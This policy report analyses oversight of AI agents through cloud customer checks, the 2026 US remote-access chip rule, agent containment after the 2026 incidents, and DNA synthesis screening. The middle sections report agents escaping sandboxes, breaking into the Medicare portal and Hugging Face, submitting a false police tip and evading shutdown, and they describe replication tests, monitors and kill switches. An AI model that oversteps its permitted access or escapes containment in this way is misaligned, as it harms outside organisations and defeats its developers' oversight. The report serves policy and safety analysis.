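The identity checks would have covered cheap ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and so the computing that most agents use. The training reports would not have helped much, because running a thousand copies of an existing model involves no training. Since the proposal concerned foreign customers, a provider would have needed some information from everyone to tell who was foreign, but an American could still have rented servers for an agent without a full check. As with bank accounts, a customer who passed the check could then have let an agent use the account.

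The proposal never became law. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, the last event on the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy collected in March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both the training reports and the resellers' duties. The 2021 order still provides a basis for identity checks if the department wants to finish the rule. For now, American providers must avoid customers on the government's sanctions lists but appear to have no general federal duty to identify their customers.

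### The rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls covered shipping a chip but not using it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

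The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will give a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the bureau accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

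If a data centre in Japan orders chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the London subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, the chips' exporter needs a licence, because the rule depends on where the parent company is based. If the data centre signs up that customer only after the chips arrive, the data centre itself needs the licence. A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks being refused chips in future. The bureau decides each application on its merits.

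In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a firm that chooses not to investigate can still be treated as knowing. The rule therefore expects exporters and data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers. This customer check is meant to trace a company's ownership, not to identify who uses the account.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data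 Centers*. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. It also counts indirect supply, such as when a reseller trains a model for a Chinese firm.

The licence requirement therefore depends on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered and on the quantity of computing power. The use matters only for one exception, which covers commercial systems that recommend products or posts but not systems that generate text or code. The requirement is the same whether a person or software operates the account. An agent working for a fraud ring in Lagos or a hobbyist in Ohio can rent any quantity without triggering it. Engineers at a Shenzhen company are covered even if they never use an agent.

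The new requirement also appears not to cover a Shenzhen company that rents chips in Virginia. Export controls apply when chips leave the United States or change use abroad, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to verify the company's identity.

The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced. The repeal also removed an export control on the weights of certain AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can host a copy without them.

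### How many copies fit under the threshold

The rule's threshold is far above the computing power an agent needs. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. Stored at eight bits each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model takes at least 13 chips. In practice an operator would use two standard servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for running the model.

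Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 252,800, about 2% of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore run up to 47 copies of such a model in one data centre before the rule required a licence. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so the number of agents could be far higher. Even if a model five times as large needed 80 chips, nine copies would stay under the threshold.

| What the customer rents | Identity check under the 2024 proposal | Licence under the November 2026 rule |
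|---|---|---|
| A small server for an agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere | Yes, for foreign customers | No |
| 16 H100s, for one copy of a trillion-parameter model | Yes, for foreign customers | No |
| 800 H100s, for 50 copies | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, if the customer or its parent is from a listed country and the chips are abroad |
| Thousands of chips, for training a large model | Yes, for foreign customers, with a report if the model could aid cyberattacks | Same as for 50 copies |

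The threshold makes more sense for training. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that training its 2024 model V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a version of the H100 with the same processing speed. The same training run would take five months on 759 chips, the most that fit under the threshold. Leading developers now train on many times that number of chips, so the rule is a real obstacle for a company trying to catch up by renting chips abroad.

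Splitting the work among several providers is also harder for someone training a model than for someone running agents. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which is why the rule counts linked data centres together. Separate copies of an agent don't need to do this, so a company could run 40 copies at each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at all of them.

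A spending cap would be a tighter limit than the threshold. If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, 16 of them would cost $768 a day, nearly four times the $200 daily cap used to illustrate Denton's proposal. Running a smaller model that fits on one chip would cost $48 a day.

The bureau's stated purpose includes the running of advanced models, and it lists coordinated cyber-espionage among the dangers. If officials want to control that use as well as training, 12 million TPP is too generous a limit, because the 47 copies of a capable model it allows could attack a great many computers at once.

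### The case for customer checks

Proposals for cloud providers to check their customers predate the current worry about agents. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States borrow the practice from banking. They thought cloud access was easier to control than chip sales, because a seller loses control of a chip on delivery, while a cloud provider knows how much computing power it is supplying and can suspend the customer at any time.

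Their scheme had a high threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changed, so that it applied only to developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues later described four jobs for providers: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They accepted that verification would have to respect customers' confidentiality and that the scheme would need other countries to join.

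The threshold is the part that does not work for agents. How much computing power an agent uses is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since an agent that empties bank accounts may run on the same five-dollar server as one that books flights. A threshold low enough to cover a single copy of a large model would also cover university laboratories and thousands of ordinary start-ups. That might be acceptable for an identity check, which takes minutes, but would be hard to justify for an export licence.

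*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. A large developer can apply these measures on its own platform. For people who run agents elsewhere, the paper discusses applying them through the companies that supply their hardware and software, including cloud providers. A provider might, for example, rent large amounts of computing power for agents only to customers who keep logs.

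Such a condition is hard to enforce if the provider cannot see what its customers run. It would be easier to require a reliable contact for every account and a quick response to complaints. If a bank reported that a rented server was attacking it, the provider could suspend the server within minutes without knowing whether an agent or a person was behind the attack. The identity record would help investigators find whoever was responsible and make it harder for that customer to return under another name.

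### Whether models can rent servers themselves

All this assumes that a person opens the account. An agent that had escaped its users' control would have to open one itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured parts of that ability with *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a computer, setting up copies elsewhere and keeping them running.

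The institute tested five leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models could rent and start servers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

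Ten attempts is an especially lenient standard for identity checks, because a provider that had rejected nine applications would have good reason to look closely at the tenth. But an agent could spread its attempts over ten providers.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models in 2025, but it still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. These figures combine many kinds of task, so they do not show how much models had improved at passing identity checks. Both sets of results also predate the much more capable models of 2026, so it would be unwise to treat the weaknesses of Claude 3.7 as a lasting barrier.

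The finding on identity checks is nevertheless the best evidence that the 2024 proposal would have done some good. When the institute tested these models, they could easily rent a server but had difficulty proving an identity. A universal check would have required them to prove an identity before renting, though an agent with a willing human helper would still have passed.

### Cost, privacy and trust

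Most commenters before the 2024 proposal expected substantial costs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that at least some providers would face them. A large provider can spread the cost over many customers, but a small host that earns a few dollars a month from each server might spend more on checking a customer than it makes in the first month. Many commenters wanted freedom to adapt the checks to the risk, and the proposal largely allowed this. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, then complained that the proposal did not explain well enough what a "risk-based" programme would require. It also objected that the definition of a provider did not reflect who actually has access to customers' information.

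These criticisms of the drafting are fair, and a clear minimum requirement for small accounts would answer most of them. For example, a host could accept a verified payment card for one small server and require identity documents from anyone who rents AI chips. The cheapest agents would then be checked only lightly, but a bank would already have identified the cardholder.

Privacy is harder to settle. Journalists, dissidents and people who run support sites have good reasons to rent a server without giving a name, and a collection of identity documents attracts thieves. Commenters also pointed to European and Californian privacy law. The 2021 order requires limits on third parties' access to the records, and a trusted intermediary could hold the documents and release a name only under a court order.

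*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, warned that checks aimed at foreigners would make American providers look like instruments of their government. It added that officials had published no clear evidence that the checks would reduce abuse. Checking all customers would weaken the first objection, because foreigners would no longer be singled out, and would also suit agents better. The second objection still holds, since nobody appears to have measured how much crime identity checks at cloud providers prevent.

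### Small foreign hosts and private machines

Some commenters told the department that capable hackers would evade any check, and others said that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. They are probably right about ordinary servers, because hosting firms exist almost everywhere and some accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name. An agent that needs only a small server could move to one of these firms within minutes.

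Advanced AI chips are different because so few companies make them, and the November rule shows how the United States can use that. The rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, even inside foreign products, and to later owners who had no part in the original sale. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

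The same leverage could support identity checks. The government could require data centres in any country, as a condition of receiving chips, to identify everyone who rents more than, say, 16 of them. This would cover foreign hosts that the 2024 proposal could not, and it would apply to agents run by Americans as well as those run by Chinese companies. But it would also extend American regulation to customers with no connection to the United States. Other governments would resent that, which would give them another reason to buy chips from Huawei.

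Rules on renting computing power do not cover machines that users own. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) considered how far agents might spread without permission. They found no decisive barrier to large numbers of agents acquiring computing power, and thought they could hide in scattered clusters that the authorities would struggle to find. They reasoned through a scenario rather than running an experiment, and left open how well agents could run on such hardware. The strongest open models need a dozen or more data-centre chips for each copy, which few people have at home.

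The checks also do not apply to an agent that runs inside the company that developed it, because the agent is not a customer. What it can reach depends on how the company contains it.

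## The 2026 agent incidents: limits on running code and reaching the internet

Developers contain their own agents mainly by controlling the computers on which the agents run programs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases where their agents had broken into or misused outside systems. Most happened during research and testing, before any customer was involved.

### How a code execution environment works

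An agent that analyses data or tests software does much of its work by writing programs. A code execution environment, or sandbox, is an isolated machine, often a simulated one inside a larger computer, where those programs run under fixed rules.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare ten years of spending on medicines. The sandbox might let the agent read one folder of price tables, give it no passwords, and allow connections to two statistics websites. If the agent's program tries to contact a third site, software outside the sandbox blocks the connection. The block works regardless of the model's goal, as long as the sandbox has no exploitable flaw and someone has set it up correctly.

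Of the sandbox's settings, network access affects outsiders the most. An agent with no network connection can damage only what is inside the sandbox. An agent with a stored copy of the web can read pages but cannot send anything to the original sites. An agent with live internet access can fill in forms, use passwords it finds and look for weaknesses in any site it can reach.

A developer running its own agent can see much more than a card issuer or an airline can, including the task, the model's written reasoning, every command and every connection. But OpenAI and Anthropic run so many agents that people read very little of this information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests had finished.

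### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to study medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's internal files and settings, retrieved non-public data and created a small test file on the server.

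The known harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on press reports, says the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company waited 29 days before emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it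 should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in a sandbox without internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to solve the test.

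Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, puts the number of agents at at least 1,200 and says that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. OpenAI's agents had been probing the platform since 13 May, according to Cross. OpenAI had some warning inside its own network, where its agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

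On 22 July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that Hugging Face had announced the breach a few days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company had therefore tested one of its most capable models with weaker monitoring than its customers' agents get.

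### Claude's actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less dramatic cases. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

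In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police through a form for tips about the city's unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

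| Incident | Who noticed | When those affected heard | Whether the site's controls helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a later review | After 84 days | The portal did not stop the agent; an earlier attempt at another agency failed |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the breach days before OpenAI took responsibility | They did not prevent the intrusion |
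| Claude's actions on various sites | Anthropic | Before Anthropic's report of 9 October | Claude got past some restrictions |
| False tip in Philadelphia, July | Anthropic | After about two months | The tip ended up marked as spam |

Anthropic considers its October cases much less severe than four break-ins it had reported earlier. In those, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such cases are to find afterwards. A first search of about 141,000 records found three of the break-ins but missed one from January, which was discovered in August. The company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

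### Who could have stopped the agents

Most of the gatekeepers in a purchase or a flight booking were not involved in these incidents. The agents had no payment card to block and no account of their own to close, although some at Hugging Face used other people's credentials. Customer checks at cloud providers and Warner's register would not have applied to them either. The remaining controls were the developer's network limits and the sites' own defences.

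The sites' defences had mixed results. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in its portal, and should have regardless of AI agents, because a human attacker could have used it too. But a website cannot easily tell a research agent's requests from other traffic, and nobody can expect a small organisation to withstand an attack by 1,200 capable agents.

The developers' limits failed for different reasons. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing internet research, so it already had internet access. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, but they found a way out. Anthropic's testing partner had set up its sandbox incorrectly. A ban on live internet access would have prevented the Medicare breach if OpenAI had enforced it, but the other two failures also called for better testing of the sandbox and monitoring that could stop an agent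 immediately.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In August, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening its security. These first measures did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

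OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this. On 23 October it said that its most advanced models, known as frontier models, would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). They now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the wider system, which automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

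The company also built a central system for stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. This addresses the failed shutdown in September. It would have made no difference to the Medicare breach, because the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to find out what its agent had done. How quickly a developer detects a problem will usually matter more than how quickly it can stop the model.

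Anthropic concentrated on testing. By the end of August it had built a classifier, a program that monitors an agent for attempts to escape or signs of unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers working with its less restricted models to run cyber tests without internet access by default, check the sandbox before each evaluation, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision.

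One of these practices is for testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no connection. Anthropic suspects that falsely telling Claude it had no connection contributed to the earlier break-ins, because Claude may have explained away signs that the systems it was attacking were real.

In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute also no longer enables internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access for a cyber test, and the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

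All of these changes are voluntary. No law required OpenAI to take its training offline or Anthropic to suspend live access, and each company can reverse its decision. The companies also chose what to pause and for how long, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping". The changes do not cover ordinary customers' agents, which still need the live web to book flights or compare prices. People who run open-weight models decide for themselves whether to set any limits.

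A voluntary promise can become binding in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The incident section of OpenAI's framework under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to investigating and containing incidents but does not set a time for halting a model. If OpenAI added its 35-second target, the state could enforce it.

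### What the law requires after an incident

The main AI laws require developers to report incidents to governments, mostly only when the harm is much graver than an agent breaking into someone else's computer. They set no clear duty to tell the computer's owner about the break-in.

| Place | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
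| New York | Large frontier developers, to the state, under the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Australia | No general duty specific to AI developers; organisations report certain breaches of personal data they hold | Depends on the law that applies |

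California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. OpenAI's framework gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip fall far below that threshold. The Hugging Face incident is a closer case, because the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is open to argument whether the agents' escape involved such deception.

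The EU's rules are broader in one respect, because the code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework has a similar limit. It covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

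In Australia, existing duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers a breach. Services Australia might have had to notify patients if the agent had taken their records, but that duty would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything. The prime minister ordered an urgent review, which was to include advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

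Even if these incidents had met California's definition, Services Australia and Hugging Face would not have learned that they were affected from a report to the Office of Emergency Services. If OpenAI had been required to warn affected organisations within 72 hours of discovering an incident, it would have had to warn Services Australia by 15 August, at least 26 days before its email of 10 September. That requirement would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach.

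Hacking law offers only a partial remedy. The agents' requests came from systems the developers ran, so a developer could not benefit, as Perplexity did, from an assistant that worked through the customer's own browser. But the US statute requires intentional access, and it would be difficult to show that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. A negligence claim might fit better, although the computers' owner would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused measurable loss.

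### Whether containment should be compulsory

The case for binding rules starts with the harm to outsiders when containment fails. Hugging Face had to repair systems damaged by a test that it had no part in and could not have stopped. Kraakman's conditions for placing a duty on a gatekeeper fit the developer well, because the developer controls the sandbox and can see what the agent does, while much of the harm falls on someone else.

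A rule for every large developer would also reduce the competitive pressure to loosen controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards. A company that accepts such delays alone gives its rivals an advantage, and it will be under pressure to loosen its controls once public attention fades.

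OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues training a frontier model by reinforcement learning. Yet under OpenAI's plan for industry standards, its work with other laboratories is voluntary and will go ahead with or without government support. Some US lawmakers want to require AI "kill switches" by law, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The September escape suggests that any such law should require regular tests of the switch, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work.

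The objection to strict rules is that they would slow useful testing and could make it less informative. A stored copy of the web cannot show how an agent behaves when it reaches a real login page or a form that sends a message to the police. If developers never test this behavior, customers may be the first to discover any problems. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need internet access, and plans to consider whether it can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. Detailed technical rules could also become outdated quickly, and a university laboratory would find them harder to follow than OpenAI would.

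These are good arguments against a complete ban on live access, but they leave room for a rule with exceptions. Developers could keep their most capable models offline by default during training and testing. For a test that needs the internet, they would name the permitted sites in advance, monitor the agent and show that they can stop it. A regulator could check the results of tests in which a model tries to escape, without prescribing the software used to contain it. The rule should depend on what a model can do, because the extra cost is easier to justify for a model that can break into computers than for one that sorts invoices.

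A duty to warn affected organisations is easier to defend because it would not delay any tests. It should apply to incidents well below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the first warning should not have to wait for a full investigation. Organisations also need to read warnings promptly. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day.

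## DNA synthesis: screening orders before they become physical

An agent that escapes its sandbox can reach computers anywhere, but it cannot send a molecule over the internet. It can send the design for a gene, which is text written in four letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA. A company or a benchtop machine must then make the molecule. A company that makes DNA to order can examine both the customer and the design before it starts, and some have done so since the late 2000s.

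A gene or protein has no effect until someone makes it, which partly answers the objection that a dangerous design, like a computer virus, can do harm without any gatekeeper's help. For this reason, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls the synthesis of nucleic acids (DNA and the related molecule RNA) a "choke point", meaning a step that designs have to pass through. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, so one supplier's refusal achieves little unless the others check their orders too.

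### How a supplier checks an order

When a university laboratory orders a gene for a study of blood clotting, the supplier receives the sequence and some details about the customer. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, use software to compare the sequence with lists of pathogen and toxin sequences. Staff review the orders that the software flags and sometimes ask the customer for further assurances.

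The customer check is separate from the sequence check. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, it assesses whether the institution is legitimate, who is ordering, and whether the stated research purpose is plausible. Suppliers need both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and someone with bad intentions may hold a respectable account. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats the customer check as an independent safeguard but not a substitute for examining the sequence.

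A DNA supplier knows much more about its product than a card issuer knows about a purchase, because it has to read the whole sequence to make the DNA. The issuer in the running-shoe example never saw the shoe size. However, the supplier cannot see what the customer will do with the DNA, and screening software only detects sequences that resemble those on its lists.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

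In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the episodes that showed existing safeguards were weak. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) set common standards so that a customer refused by one member could not simply order from another.

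The first federal requirement, in April 2024, was a condition of funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers were to screen orders of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) from 26 April 2025, and orders of 50 or more from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

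Nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers", which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also identify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities, and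 keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, after a phased introduction.

The main improvement is that NIST will now test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. The health and agriculture departments will maintain a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

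The policy still does not bind a privately funded laboratory or a supplier that sells only to private customers. It says officials should encourage screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce it.

| Place | Is screening mandatory in December 2026? | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only as a condition of federal research funding, with the new requirements phasing in | Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would help extend screening to the private market |
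| United Kingdom | No; the government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 | Ministers are considering legislation |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty | The proposed Biotech Act would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

The EU proposal is the strictest of these. Mehta and Hopkins report that it would have member states audit suppliers and would allow fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, and they expect adoption in 2027. In Britain, a minister said in a parliamentary answer in February that the 2024 guidance was voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). By August, ministers were considering a law requiring suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and to report suspicious requests, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

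Unusually, many of the companies that would have to screen orders want screening to be mandatory. Screening costs money, and suppliers that do it must compete with firms that don't. NTI says major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by researchers, security experts and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening. Large firms have another reason to favour regulation, since they can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn against rules that protect incumbents. But firms that skip screening do have a cost advantage, and a rule tied to research grants only partly removes it.

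### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software checks for sequences similar to those of known threats, so it could miss a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI design tools had made this a practical concern. According to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, the team included people from Microsoft, the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, the research contractors Battelle and RTX BBN, the DNA suppliers IDT and Twist Bioscience, and the screening company Aclid.

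The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a test of the tools that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Researchers used openly available AI software to generate thousands of variants of proteins of concern, then checked whether the tools would flag the corresponding DNA. Not every tool could detect the variants reliably, and thousands went unflagged. After their developers updated them, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work.

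The remaining 3% is an average across tools, so a supplier with a weaker tool would miss more. The study used computer models rather than laboratory tests to predict which variants would work, so it cannot show how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. Because it tested altered versions of known proteins, it also does not show how well screening would detect a harmful protein unlike anything on the lists.

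The study is still encouraging, because once the team had found the weakness, suppliers could update their screening without anyone retraining or recalling the AI models that produced the designs. But suppliers will have to keep updating it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a further evaluation of four screening systems, whose researchers warned that progress in protein design would soon require more robust tools.

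NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another aid, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, and a supplier could use the watermark to learn where a design came from. As with signed web requests, this helps honest users identify themselves, but a supplier can't conclude anything from a missing watermark.

### What 97% means for the people who review alerts

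Screening software with a 97% detection rate can still flag mostly harmless orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders a year and 100 of them are dangerous. If the software catches 97% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 97 dangerous orders and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of flagged orders would be dangerous.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
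|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless orders | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All orders | 10,096 | 989,904 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 104 is real, but the software has cut the number of orders that need review from a million to about 10,100. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take some 5,050 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. An industry as a whole could afford this, but it would be a burden for a small firm that needs a biologist to judge each alert.

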